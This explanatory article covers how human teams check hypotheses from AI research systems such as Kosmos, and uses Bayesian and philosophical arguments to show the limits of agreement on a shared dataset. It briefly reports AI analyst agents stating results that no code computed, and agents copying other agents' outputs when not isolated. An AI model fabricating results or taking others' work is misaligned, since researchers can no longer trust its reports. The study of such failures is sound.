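# Checking AI-generated scientific hypotheses by independent human analysis, and what agreement shows

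## What a human check of an AI-generated hypothesis consists of

An AI research system is software that takes a dataset and a research question, proposes hypotheses, writes and runs code to test them, and reports the results. It is built around a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, and can also search the literature, execute code and keep notes. Laboratory tests of its claims can take months, so people often start by having a human team analyse the same data and comparing the conclusions. The two sides agree when they reach the same conclusion, which can be a verdict on whether the data support the hypothesis, the direction of an effect, or its size. How strong this agreement is as evidence depends on what the human team did, because a "human check" can be anything from an afternoon's reading to a year of new experiments.

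### How Kosmos produces a hypothesis

Edison Scientific, a company that grew out of the research organisation FutureHouse, released the AI research system Kosmos in November 2025. To start a run, a scientist provides an objective in ordinary language and a dataset with a description of its contents. The objective can be broad. In one run, scientists supplied gene-activity measurements from the brains of mice of different ages and asked why neurons in the entorhinal cortex, a region that Alzheimer's disease affects early, might be more prone than other neurons to accumulate proteins. Kosmos can handle about five gigabytes of data and works poorly with raw images or raw sequencing files, so people have usually cleaned, labelled and normalised the data beforehand. This preparation is part of the pipeline, the chain of steps from raw measurements to reported result.

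The system then works in cycles, running several agents in parallel in each one. An agent is a language model with a task and the tools to carry it out. Some agents write and run analysis code on the dataset, while others search for papers and read them. They all add their results to a shared, structured record, which the developers call a world model, and the system uses it to set the next tasks. A language model can hold only a limited amount of text in view at once, so earlier systems could take only a limited number of steps before they ran out of room (Rodriques and Hinks, 2025, *Kosmos*). The shared record gets around this limit. A Kosmos run can last up to 12 hours and include about 200 agent tasks. On average, it reads 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code.

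In the mouse run, an analysis of old mice found that a gene, *Atp10a*, was more active in entorhinal neurons than in the comparison neurons. A literature search identified its product as a flippase, a protein that keeps certain fat molecules on the inner side of the cell membrane. Further analysis showed that the gene's activity in entorhinal neurons fell with age. Related genes could have made up for the loss, but nine other flippase genes declined as well. These findings led to the hypothesis that ageing entorhinal neurons expose a fat molecule that works as an "eat me" signal, and that microglia, the brain's immune cells, then engulf these neurons. Another analysis found rising activity in the microglial genes for recognising and engulfing such cells.

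Kosmos generates a report with three or four accounts of this kind, each containing about 25 claims, so a checker has 75 to 100 claims to review. Each claim links to the code or the passage in a paper that it came from, so the checker can trace it. Judging by outside scientists' ratings of a sample, roughly one in five claims will be inaccurate. Rodriques and Hinks warn that Kosmos often follows up results that are statistically significant but scientifically irrelevant. They often run it several times on the same objective to sample the different routes it can take.

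Edison has since changed the design. White, Skarlinski and colleagues (*How We Built Kosmos*, 2026) call the 2025 version "Legacy Kosmos" and describe its successor as a persistent code-writing agent that discusses the approach with its user and takes feedback as it works. A scientist who steered the analysis in this way can hardly serve as a separate check on it. Even the 2025 design left much to people. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, 2026) review prominent cases of AI discovery and find that humans still specified the problem, provided the dataset and defined the criteria for success.

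### Four kinds of check

A checker can read the AI's report and code, rerun the code, analyse the same data without seeing the AI's analysis, or collect new data. Each check is stronger than the one before in the sense that it takes less of the AI's work on trust.

**Reading** works much better with the code and logs than with the report alone. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) compared the two conditions for four kinds of research fault, using a language model as the auditor, and found that access to logs and code made detection significantly more accurate for all four. One of the faults was post-hoc selection, where a system tries many analyses and reports the ones that came out well. This is almost undetectable from a finished report but visible in the logs, which record everything the system tried. Logs also expose invented results. In pilot runs for *Many AI Analysts,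 One Dataset*, a study of AI data analysts, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) found that some agents confidently reported results that no code had computed. But because the reader follows the machine's reasoning in the machine's order, they can easily accept a step that is plausible but wrong.

**Rerunning the code** tests whether the stated analysis gives the stated numbers. It can reveal the coding mistakes, transcription errors and faulty record keeping that Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) list in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*. Their analysts retested claims from 145 published papers. Where data and code were both available, they ran the original code, adapting it if necessary, and got exactly the published numbers for 75% of papers. Where they had only the data and wrote new code from the paper's description, the figure fell to 43%, though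 on just 22 or so papers. Some of that gap probably reflects descriptions too vague to turn back into code. An AI system that stores its own code ought to do well when that code is rerun, so a pass means little. If the code selects the wrong column, rerunning it will repeat the error, but new code written from the description might expose it.

In **a separate analysis of the same data**, the human team receives the question and the dataset but not the machine's code, and makes its own decisions about cleaning, variables and statistical model. Because the hypothesis came from the machine, the question needs careful wording to keep the team blind to the machine's result. For example, the team could be asked to "estimate the relation between gene X and the response" rather than to "show that gene X predicts the response". This wording also specifies what the team should estimate, a precaution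 that Bertran and colleagues took with their AI analysts. Without it, one analyst may report an odds ratio and another a risk difference, and their results will seem to disagree even though they answer different questions.

Two analyses are independent when an error in one does not make the same error in the other more likely. Working separately does not guarantee independence, because two teams who never speak can still make the same error if they start from the same faulty file.

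Published outside checks of Kosmos tend to fall somewhat short of a blind analysis. Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, took three hypotheses that Kosmos had generated about the effects of radiation, rebuilt the analyses on the same public datasets, and asked whether the proposed genes did any better than genes picked at random. They knew what Kosmos had reported, so this was an audit by people with the answer in hand. It was still informative:

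- Kosmos had proposed that cells with more active DNA-repair genes would respond more strongly to radiation through p53, a protein that switches on protective genes. Across four cell lines the correlation was −0.40, the opposite of what the hypothesis implied, and 76% of random five-gene sets gave a correlation at least as strong in one direction or the other.
- Kosmos had named two genes as predictors of how breast cancer cells respond. One, *OGT*, looked no better than a random gene. The other, *CDO1*, had a correlation of 0.70 with the response across 16 cell lines, which only 0.39% of random genes matched.
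- A 12-gene score for predicting the return of prostate cancer ranked 248 patients better than most random scores did, but the difference in risk that it picked out was nothing unusual.

Nusrat and Nusrat count these as one false result, one well-supported discovery (*CDO1*) and one uncertain result. "False" seems too strong, since four cell lines are hardly enough to refute a hypothesis; the data did not support it. The *CDO1* result also needs caution. If Kosmos picked the gene by scanning this same dataset, the gene would stand out from random ones here whether or not the relation holds in other data. Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that using the same datasets as Kosmos limits their check.

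**Collecting new data** means that the check and the original analysis share only the hypothesis, provided the new measurements do not repeat the faults of the old ones. The data can come from a new experiment or from a dataset gathered by someone else for another purpose. Edison's team checked the mouse result against another group's measurements of ageing mouse brains. The decline in flippase genes appeared again, in a milder form, and Rodriques and Hinks report a similar decline in brain tissue from people with Alzheimer's disease. Kosmos's own data-analysis agent did this work, with the claim to be tested in its prompt. The check therefore used new data but not a new analyst, and both matter when judging its independence.

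The weaker checks are still needed alongside the stronger ones. When new data contradict a claim, someone has to read the code to find out why.

### Reproduction, robustness and replication

Researchers have names for these checks but have used them loosely. The Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) admits that the Center's own "Reproducibility projects" collected new data, which most people would call replication. It settles on three definitions:

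- **Reproduction**: the same question, the same data and the same analysis.
- **Robustness check**: the same question and the same data, with a different analysis that is also justifiable.
- **Replication**: the same question, with independent data.

The labels are worth checking in reports about AI. Kosmos's developers also gave its data-analysis agent the original mouse dataset and the claim five times, and called these "replication" runs. All five runs supported the claim, but they were not replications by the definitions above because they reused the original data.

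Rerunning the code and writing new code from the same description are both reproductions. A separate blind analysis can be classified only after it is compared with the machine's. It is a reproduction if the human team made the same decisions as the machine, and a robustness check if the decisions differ. The Center for Open Science is now building benchmarks that test language-model systems on all three tasks, with expert teams assessing a subset of the papers to provide a human baseline.

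Each term goes with a different question that people might want agreement to answer, and the *CDO1* claim can serve to keep them apart.

A reproduction checks whether the calculation was done correctly. Given the 16 cell lines and a fixed method for scoring their response, the correlation has only one correct value. If the human analyst and the AI both get 0.70, that is good evidence that neither made a calculation error.

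*Does the conclusion hold under other reasonable analyses?* To score the response, Nusrat and Nusrat took the 250 genes whose reaction to radiation varied most, sorted them into three clusters and averaged within each. Another analyst could reasonably have used 500 genes, or a correlation based on ranks. One human team tries only one set of these analytic choices, possibly the same set, so agreement answers this question only to the extent that the two sets differed.

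The people checking the hypothesis can ask whether it is true of breast cancer cells in general, including cells that nobody has measured yet. A regularity in these 16 cell lines, however carefully computed, is so far a pattern in one dataset, and it is a finding only if it would still hold in new data. If someone had mislabelled two of the cell lines, a machine and a human team could agree to three decimal places and both be wrong. Replication directly tests whether the pattern holds beyond this dataset. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) describes replication as "independent evidence for previous claims".

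A yes to one question does not guarantee a yes to the next. The Center for Open Science makes the same point about its own field, where successful reproduction does not by itself imply successful replication.

Bisht and colleagues note that in mathematics, a proof checker, a program that tests every step of a formal proof, verifies a result or returns the error within seconds. No such checker exists for claims about cells or societies. Testing them can take months, and the results need interpreting before they count as evidence.

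### Many-analyst studies

A check by one human team gives little idea of how much other teams' results would vary. A many-analyst study measures that variation. The organisers give the same dataset and hypothesis to many teams, who work without seeing each other's analyses, and then compare their estimates and conclusions. Because the data and question are fixed, any differences in the answers must come from what the analysts did. In a well-known example from 2018, 29 teams examined whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin. Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues (2021), in *Consensus-based guidance for conducting and reporting multi-analyst studies*, set out how to run and report such projects, which can take dozens of teams months or years. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) extended the design to 100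 published studies. For one claim from each study, at least five analysts reanalysed the data, and peers judged whether the reanalyses were statistically appropriate.

AI agents can now replace the teams at much lower cost. Bertran and colleagues used agents to produce nearly 5,000 analyses of three datasets, varying the language model and the wording of the instructions. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), 150 agents each tested six hypotheses on ten years of trading data for a single stock-market fund. The researchers had to run each agent in its own isolated computing environment during the first stage, because agents in trial runs without isolation had found and copied other agents' outputs.

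## Calculating how much agreement can raise the probability of a finding

Agreement between two analyses can be strong evidence if their errors are independent, but it adds no evidence if one analysis simply copies the other. Most human checks of AI-generated hypotheses fall somewhere between these cases. To work out roughly how much agreement should raise the probability of a hypothesis, a checker needs to estimate how plausible the hypothesis was beforehand, how often each analysis is wrong, and how often both are wrong for the same reason.

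### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change the probability of a hypothesis. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that the hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Assessing the unreliability of the medical literature*, write the rule in this form:

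odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Goodman and Greenland cite a convention in which a ratio above 20 is strong evidence, 5 to 20 is moderate, and 3 to 5 is weak.

Suppose, for illustration, that an AI system proposes that a gene affects how cells respond to radiation, that 10% of such proposals are true, and that an analysis supports a true proposal with probability 0.8 and a false one with probability 0.2. One positive analysis then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4, which raises the odds that the proposal is true from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of 4/13 or about 31%. The proposal is still more likely false than true, because false proposals were nine times as common as true ones before the analysis.

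Nusrat and Nusrat found that only 0.39% of random genes matched the correlation of *CDO1*. This estimates the denominator of the ratio, the probability of such a result for a gene with no special role. Nobody has estimated the numerator, which is how often a gene that does predict the response would show so high a correlation in 16 cell lines.

### When two results can be multiplied

Now a human team studies the same question and agrees that the evidence supports the hypothesis. If the two sides' errors are unrelated, each positive verdict multiplies the odds by 4, so the two together multiply the odds by 16. The odds rise from 1:9 to 16:9, and the probability rises to 64%.

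This multiplication requires conditional independence, meaning that once we know whether the hypothesis is true, learning one side's verdict doesn't change the probability of the other's. Unconditional independence would be the wrong requirement, because two good analyses often agree when both verdicts depend on whether the hypothesis is true, much as a sore throat and a fever often occur together because flu causes both.

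*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) describes a case where the condition fails. An observer who knows that a defendant is guilty learns that the first ten jurors have voted "not guilty". The observer will expect the eleventh juror to do the same, because the evidence they all saw must be misleading. Similarly, an observer might know that a gene has no effect and then learn that an AI system found one. If this makes it more likely, from the observer's point of view, that the human team will find one too, the errors are not independent and the ratios cannot be multiplied.

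### Adding a shared error

A shared error is a fault in the data, the pipeline or the assumptions that leads both sides to the same wrong conclusion. Two swapped sample labels could cause one. Suppose that for 15% of false hypotheses, a fault of this kind makes both sides report an effect. Each side's total false-positive rate stays at 0.2, so neither looks any less accurate than before. In the remaining 85% of false cases, each side must then go wrong on its own with some probability *f*:

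0.15 + 0.85 × *f* = 0.2, so *f* ≈ 0.059

The probability that both sides report an effect that does not exist is therefore

0.15 + 0.85 × 0.059² ≈ 0.153

If the hypothesis is false, the probability that both analyses support it is 0.153, compared with 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 when their errors were independent. The probability that both detect a real effect is still 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so the likelihood ratio of two positive verdicts falls from 16 to 0.64/0.153, or about 4.2. The two verdicts together raise the probability of the hypothesis to 32%, compared with 31% after the AI's analysis alone.

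The same calculation for 1,000 hypotheses, 100 of them true, also shows what a disagreement is worth:

| Outcome | True hypotheses | False hypotheses, independent errors | False hypotheses, shared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI positive, human team positive | 64 | 36 | 138 |
| AI positive, human team negative | 16 | 144 | 42 |

If the errors are independent, the team's agreement raises the probability from 31% to 64%, and its disagreement lowers it to 10%. With the shared error, agreement raises it only to 32% and disagreement lowers it only to 27%, so a team could check carefully for months and barely change what anyone should believe. Measuring each side's accuracy separately would not reveal the problem, because both sides are right exactly as often as they are when their errors are independent.

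The result changes little if the shared error also affects true hypotheses. The calculation assumed that it affects only false ones. If it also makes both sides report an effect for 15% of true hypotheses, and each side's total detection rate stays at 0.8, the likelihood ratio is still about 4.2. The size of the shared error matters much more. If it is 5% instead of 15%, two positive verdicts give a probability of 49% that the hypothesis is true.

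### The ceiling

It might seem that more analysts would solve the problem. Suppose that *n* analysts all give a positive verdict. If the hypothesis is true, the probability of this cannot exceed 1. If the hypothesis is false, the probability cannot fall below 0.15, because the shared error alone makes all of them positive that often. So for any number of analysts,

likelihood ratio ≤ 1/0.15 ≈ 6.7

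Agreement can raise prior odds of 1:9 to at most 0.74, a probability of about 43%. In general, the highest probability that agreement can produce is *R*/(*R* + *s*), where *R* is the prior odds and *s* is the rate of the shared error.

| Probability beforehand | One positive verdict | Two, independent errors | Two, 15% shared error | Ceiling with 15% shared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 14% | 4% | 6% |
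| 10% | 31% | 64% | 32% | 43% |
| 50% | 80% | 94% | 81% | 87% |

John Ioannidis, an epidemiologist, had derived the same limit for published research. *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (2005) defines "bias" as the proportion of analyses that should not have produced a positive result but are reported as positive anyway. His *Author's Reply to Goodman and Greenland* (2007) states the limit and a practical rule that follows from it, which is that a finding can become more than 50% credible only if the bias is smaller than the prior odds. In the gene example the prior odds are 1:9, so no amount of agreement could make the hypothesis more likely true than false unless the shared error were below about 11%.

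In this example, unanimous agreement leaves the probability well below the ceiling. Each analyst misses a real effect 20% of the time, so a large group will rarely be unanimous about a real effect, whereas the shared error makes every analyst's verdict positive. Three unanimous positive verdicts give a probability of about 27%, lower than with two. Nine give just over 9%, which is lower than the 10% before any analysis.

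Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same effect in a model of police line-ups. Witnesses normally pick out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. A few line-ups are faulty, perhaps because the suspect stands out from the others, and then 90% of witnesses choose the suspect, guilty or not. If 1% of line-ups are faulty and the suspect is initially as likely to be guilty as innocent, no number of unanimous witnesses can establish guilt with 95% certainty. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is faulty, confidence in guilt peaks at five unanimous witnesses and is lower with ten than with three. Gunn and colleagues connect this to a rule of ancient Jewish law under which a defendant whom all the judges condemned went free.

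In a very large group, by contrast, a majority vote will almost certainly be positive if the hypothesis is true, and will be positive about 15% of the time if it is false, so a positive majority brings the probability close to the ceiling of 43%. Dietrich and List prove the general version of this for juries. Adding jurors makes the majority verdict more likely to match the best possible reading of the evidence, but doesn't change how often the evidence is misleading. If the standard for conviction is above the ceiling, even a unanimous vote of ten million jurors will not meet it. Dietrich and List's formula also allows for evidence that hides a real effect. If the dataset fails to reveal a true effect 10% of the time, the ceiling in the gene example drops from 43% to 40%.

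These two models differ on whether the exact split of votes matters. In the gene example, 80 positive verdicts out of 100 would be far stronger evidence than 100 out of 100, because the shared error would have made every verdict positive. In Dietrich and List's model, misleading evidence persuades the same proportion of jurors as good evidence does, so a large jury's split adds no information beyond which side won. Which model fits a particular check depends on the kind of artefact involved. Unanimity is a reason for suspicion if the artefact would produce a much cleaner pattern than real biology usually does, but the split will not help detect an artefact that looks like an ordinary, modest effect.

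### How firm the ceiling is

Goodman and Greenland object to this kind of calculation, partly because it turns every result into a yes or no, which discards the strength of the evidence. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no effect. For a study with an 80% chance of detecting the effect, they calculate that a p-value of exactly 0.05 multiplies the odds that the effect is real by 2.7, while a p-value of 0.001 multiplies them by 99. If the only information is that the p-value was 0.05 or less, both results multiply the odds by 16.

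Goodman and Greenland also object to the bias term in Ioannidis's formula. They point out that, with this term included, even an extremely strict significance threshold cannot make a study convincing. With 30% bias and a 95% chance of detecting a real effect, the likelihood ratio can never exceed 3.2. Ioannidis's definition of bias covers everything from fraud to emphasising a secondary result, and Goodman and Greenland argue that these practices do not distort evidence equally. They want firm data on how common each practice is before anyone assigns a value to bias. Ioannidis replied that the equations work with any p-value threshold and that numerous studies had found strong bias across research designs.

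Both objections have some force for human checks of AI hypotheses. Reporting estimates as well as verdicts can help only if shared faults tend to produce smaller effects than the one observed. Swapped labels or a badly processed batch can produce a p-value of 0.0001 as well as one of 0.04, and in that case two analysts who both find the smaller value have measured the same artefact precisely. The second objection is harder to answer. The 15% in the gene example is invented, and in a real check somebody would have to estimate it from what the two sides had in common. It seems better to do the calculation with a low and a high guess than to leave the shared error out, which amounts to assuming it is zero.

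New data can raise the probability above the ceiling. Suppose the AI and the human team have agreed about the gene, leaving the odds at 4.2:9. One positive analysis of a new dataset, with the same error rates but no faults in common with the old one, multiplies those odds by 4 again and gives a probability of about 65%. No number of further analyses of the original dataset could raise it that high. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, calculated how quickly independent studies raise the probability when there is no bias. With starting odds of 1:10, the probability of a real effect is 90% if at least three out of ten well-powered studies are statistically significant.

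### Why more analysis cannot add information

The ceiling is a special case of a result in information theory called the data-processing inequality. Picture a chain in which the state of the world influences the dataset, and the dataset influences the analysts' reports. If the reports depend on the world only through the dataset, then

information in all the reports about the world ≤ information in the dataset about the world

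Information here means mutual information, which measures how much, on average, knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The inequality holds for any number of reports and any method of analysis.

A version in terms of likelihood ratios is easier to apply. Each possible dataset has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable that dataset is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Someone who hears only that the analysts agreed does not know which dataset they had. The likelihood ratio of their agreement is therefore a weighted average of the ratios of all the datasets that could have led them to agree, so it cannot be larger than the largest of those ratios. In the gene example, a perfect reading of the data would be positive for every true hypothesis and for 15% of false ones, which gives the ratio of 6.7.

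A second analysis can still help to establish what the dataset supports, because the first analyst may have made a coding mistake or chosen a poor model. It cannot correct a misleading dataset, and a dataset can mislead by chance even if it contains no mistakes. If 16 cell lines happen to show a correlation that does not exist in other cells, every competent analyst of those 16 will find it.

The inequality applies only when the analysts bring no outside knowledge. A biologist on the human team might know that one of the cell lines is often contaminated, or that the measuring device drifts in warm weather. The team's verdict can then contain information that the dataset does not. But if the team finds the hypothesis plausible because of well-known papers, and a reader has already used the same papers to arrive at the 10%, raising the probability because of the team's verdict counts those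 papers twice.

Another limitation is that standard information theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that real observers can learn a great deal from computation alone. Its example is AlphaZero, a game-playing program that became superhuman without any human data, starting only from the rules and a learning algorithm. By the standard measures it learned almost nothing, which is clearly wrong in practice. Likewise, five gigabytes of gene measurements mean little to a person before they are analysed, and a more powerful analysis may find a real pattern that a weaker one missed. This does not raise the ceiling, which already assumes a perfect reading of the data.

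### What happens when a machine proposes many hypotheses

When a system produces as many hypotheses as Kosmos does, people usually check a selection from a long list, and the length of that list matters.

Suppose a machine tests 200 hypotheses, of which 10 are true. This is a prior of 5%, lower than before. The AI's own analysis supports 8 of the true ones and 38 of the 190 false ones. A human team then checks those 46 positives:

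| | True | False | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI positive | 8 | 38 | 17% |
| Human team agrees, independent errors | 6.4 | 7.6 | 46% |
| Human team agrees, 15% shared error | 6.4 | 29 | 18% |

The check removes most of the 38 false hypotheses when errors are independent. With the shared error, it removes only about nine of them, along with one or two true hypotheses, so the list hardly improves.

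The worse check also produces a higher agreement rate. With independent errors, the human team confirms 14 of the AI's 46 positives, or 30%. With the shared error, it confirms about 35, or 77%. If all the AI's positives were true, the team would confirm 80% of them. A reported agreement rate of around 80% could therefore mean either that the AI is nearly always right or that the human team repeats most of the AI's mistakes.

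Suppose that the developers announce only the agreements. A reader sees hypotheses that both a machine and a human team support, but isn't told that the machine tested 200 or that the team disagreed with it on some. The reader will probably assume that each hypothesis was reasonably likely to be true before it was tested. Two independent positive verdicts would raise a 50% prior to 94%, but the correct probability for a hypothesis on this list is at most 46%.

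In a more extreme example from Ioannidis, researchers test 100,000 gene variants for a link with schizophrenia, and about ten of the links are real. If a study has a 60% chance of detecting a real link, a result that just reaches statistical significance raises the probability that the link is real from 0.01% to about 0.12%. With 10% bias, the probability rises to only 0.044%.

Selective announcement can also hide failed checks of the same hypothesis. Suppose five human teams independently check one AI hypothesis, and the developers report that "a human team reached the same conclusion" if at least one did. At least one team will almost certainly agree if the hypothesis is true, but the probability of this is still 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, if it is false. The report therefore multiplies the odds by only 1.5 instead of 4. In the original example, with a 10% prior, it raises the probability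 from 31% to 40%, while a single team's agreement would have raised it to 64%.

Ioannidis used a calculation of this kind to argue that findings in "hot" fields, where many teams compete, are less likely to be true. Goodman and Greenland showed that this conclusion needs qualifying, because the calculation applies when we know only that one or more studies were positive. A particular positive study, taken alone and with the right prior, is equally strong evidence however many other teams are working on the question. Readers of a human check therefore need to know how it was chosen for reporting. If the developers committed in advance to reporting a particular team's verdict, that verdict has its full weight, although the other four verdicts would be evidence too. It has less than its full weight if they picked it afterwards because it was favourable.

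Goodman and Greenland also warn against penalising the same weakness twice. A low prior already reflects how few hypotheses from a broad search are true, so the breadth of the search does not justify adding a bias term as well. This seems right as long as the check uses new data. On the original data, the earlier caution about *CDO1* still applies, to the human team as well as the machine. If the dataset contains 20,000 genes, about 78 of them would match that correlation, and a team that retests whichever one the machine picked will find it again. The low prior accounts for how rare real predictors are, but it does not make the second analysis independent of the first.

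### When a second source of the same kind is better

This suggests that a check should differ from the original analysis as much as possible. Philosophers call the general idea the variety-of-evidence thesis, which says that varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly than repeated evidence of one kind, other things being equal. *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2002) presents a model in which the thesis is sometimes false.

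In their model, an instrument is either fully reliable or useless, and nobody knows which. A reliable instrument always gives the right answer. A useless one gives a positive report at random with probability *a*, whatever the truth. The probability that an instrument is reliable is *r*. After one positive report, a scientist can get a second from the same instrument or from another one, whose reliability is unrelated to the first. A second positive report raises the probability of the hypothesis in either case. It raises it more when it comes from the other instrument if

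1 − 2(1 − *a*)(1 − *r*) > 0

and less if this quantity is negative. The second case arises when an instrument has more than a 50% chance of being both useless and about to give a negative report. A useless instrument of this sort seldom gives two positives in a row. When an instrument does, the reports are evidence that it works, and this makes both of them more credible. Two different instruments cannot vouch for each other in the same way.

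Agreement can raise the probability of a finding by a large amount. The table below starts from a 10% prior and assumes that the instruments directly measure whether the hypothesis is true. The last row uses a different model, in which a useless instrument always gives the same answer instead of random ones.

| Evidence | *r* = 0.2, *a* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.5, *a* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One positive report | 20% | 25% |
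| Second positive, different instrument | 36% | 50% |
| Second positive, same instrument, random if useless | 45% | 36% |
| Second positive, same instrument, stuck if useless | 20% | 25% |

Bovens and Hartmann also found that when one instrument tests two different predictions of a hypothesis, a second positive report can lower the probability that the hypothesis is true. This happens when the instrument is probably useless, useless instruments usually give positive reports, and the predictions are unlikely to hold even if the hypothesis is true. Suppose *r* is 0.2, *a* is 0.8, and each prediction holds with probability 0.3 if the hypothesis is true and 0.1 if it is false. From a prior of 10%, the first positive report raises the probability to 10.5% and the second lowers it to 10.3%. The probability drops slightly because the second positive report makes it more likely that the instrument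 is useless. There is the same reason to doubt a pipeline that supports every prediction an AI system derives from its hypothesis.

The last row of the table follows a criticism in Claveau's *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (2013). Claveau replaced Bovens and Hartmann's random instruments with systematically biased ones, and the variety-of-evidence thesis held again, because a biased instrument repeats its first answer whether it is right or wrong, so its second report adds nothing. The thesis still failed in some cases when Claveau allowed sources to be partly independent, but according to Claveau and Grenier, only when the sources were very likely to be unreliable.

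Both kinds of failure occur in AI data analysis, and they call for different checks. An AI agent that occasionally invents a number or makes a coding error fails more or less at random. Running it again is an easy and effective test for this, because it is unlikely to make the same error twice. Kosmos's five repeat runs on the mouse data provide useful evidence about such errors. A mislabelled sample, like a stuck instrument, causes the same error every time, so all five runs would have reproduced its effect, as would a human team that started from the same file.

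Many real sources fall between these extremes. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) models instruments that are reliable but make random errors, and others that are biased but don't always give the same answer. This probably describes a human team better, since a team will notice some of the faults in a dataset and miss others. *Variety of Evidence* (2020) defines variety using entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and finds that the thesis holds in many models but not in general. For a human check of an AI hypothesis, it makes sense to identify the most likely faults and choose a second source that does not share them.

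## Arguments over whether agreement on the same data confirms anything

The gene example needed a figure for how often both sides make the same mistake, and in practice nobody has one. Philosophers of science have spent decades on the underlying question of when agreement between different methods gives a good reason to believe a result. They call a result robust if several different methods produce it. This is broader than a robustness check as defined earlier, because the methods can be experiments or theoretical models as well as analyses of one dataset. *Derivational robustness and indirect confirmation* notes that Woodward calls it inferential robustness when people draw the same conclusion from one set of data under varied assumptions. Much of the debate concerns models and experiments, but its arguments also apply to a human team reanalysing an AI system's dataset.

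### The case for agreement

Population biologists use simplified mathematical models because nobody could solve a complete one, so a result might come from the biology or from the simplifications. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) suggested treating the same problem with several models that simplify in different ways but share a biological assumption. He summarized the idea as "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". If the models all give a similar result, it probably doesn't depend on the details of any one of them.

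One of Levins's examples was the claim that species in uncertain environments evolve to tolerate a wide range of conditions. A model with two distinct habitats and one with a continuous range of environments both gave this result. But both models assumed that evolution moves towards the best possible population, and they ignored genetics. Levins therefore added a third model with an explicit genetic system, which supported the same conclusion.

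Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, gave a general reason why agreement should help. If each step in a chain of reasoning has probability *p* of error, a chain of *m* steps has no errors with probability (1 − *p*)^*m*. An analysis with 20 steps and a 2% chance of error at each has only a 67% chance of being sound. With a second, entirely separate analysis of the same length, the chance that at least one is sound rises to 89%. If the two reach the same result, that result is right as long as either analysis is sound.

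This helps with AI systems, whose analyses can run to thousands of lines of code, but it helps less when the two analyses share steps. If both depend on the same first ten steps, perhaps because someone cleaned and labelled the data before either side saw it, the 89% falls to 79%.

The physicist Jean Perrin provided the standard historical example by measuring Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a fixed amount of a substance, with many different methods. The philosopher Wesley Salmon, whom Stegenga and Menon (2017) quote in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, thought that the agreement would have been miraculous if atoms and molecules did not exist. This "no coincidence" argument can be set out as follows:

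1. Several analyses have reached the same result.
2. If the result is wrong, every one of them went wrong, and in a way that gave the same answer.
3. The analyses could only have gone wrong for unrelated reasons.
4. Errors with unrelated causes rarely produce the same answer.
5. If the result is right, we would expect the analyses to agree.
6. The agreement is therefore strong evidence that the result is right.

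Most critics attack the third premise. When both analyses use the same data, whether the premise holds depends on what "the result" means. It is plausible if the result is a calculated number, such as the *CDO1* correlation in the 16 cell lines. It is false if the result is a claim about breast cancer cells in general, because both analyses share any fault in the data.

### Agreement that comes from shared assumptions

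Levins's own paper describes a result that he considered too fragile to count as a biological fact, although two quite different models both imply it. The result is that a species with a higher natural growth rate will have a smaller average population. One model is a simple equation for a single species, and the other describes many predators and prey. But in both models, a high growth rate also makes an overcrowded population crash faster, which nobody had intended when defining the growth rate. Adding deaths from an outside predator to the simple equation can reverse the result.

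Wimsatt describes a larger case from the 1970s, when nearly all mathematical models of group selection, in which natural selection favours some groups of organisms over others, predicted that it would rarely matter. The biologist Michael Wade then tested it in laboratory populations of flour beetles and found that it could overpower selection between individuals. He went back to 12 of the models and identified five common assumptions, all biologically unrealistic and unfavourable to group selection. Every model made at least three of these assumptions, and five models made all of them. The modellers included both supporters and sceptics of group selection. Wimsatt thinks they made the same simplifications without noticing because they all thought of groups as mere collections of individuals.

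Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober made this objection in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1993). They argued that the models could not be independent because Levins had required them to share a biological assumption. They also distinguished three situations, which Weisberg (2005) summarises in *Robustness Analysis*. A theorist may know that at least one of the models is true, know that all of them are false, or not know either way. If one model is true, anything that all the models imply must be true. Orzack and Sober say that agreement provides no evidence in the other two situations.

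This standard seems too strict for data analysis. A checker rarely knows that either of two analyses is flawless, yet their agreement can still make their shared answer more likely to be right. But Orzack and Sober are correct that agreement doesn't guarantee the answer is right, and that it could result entirely from what the two analyses have in common.

Levins replied that observation had never dropped out of the method, because it guides the choice of the common assumption and later tests the predictions. Weisberg develops this into a more precise account, using the effect of a pesticide on predators and their prey. In the simplest model,

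average number of predators / average number of prey = *rb*/*m*

where *r* is the growth rate of the prey, *m* is the death rate of the predators, and *b* measures how efficiently predators turn captured prey into offspring. A pesticide that kills both species lowers *r* and raises *m*, so the ratio falls and the prey gain relative to their predators. This still happens in models that limit the prey's numbers or the predators' appetite. Another prediction of the simplest model, that both populations will rise and fall in regular cycles forever, disappears with a slight change.

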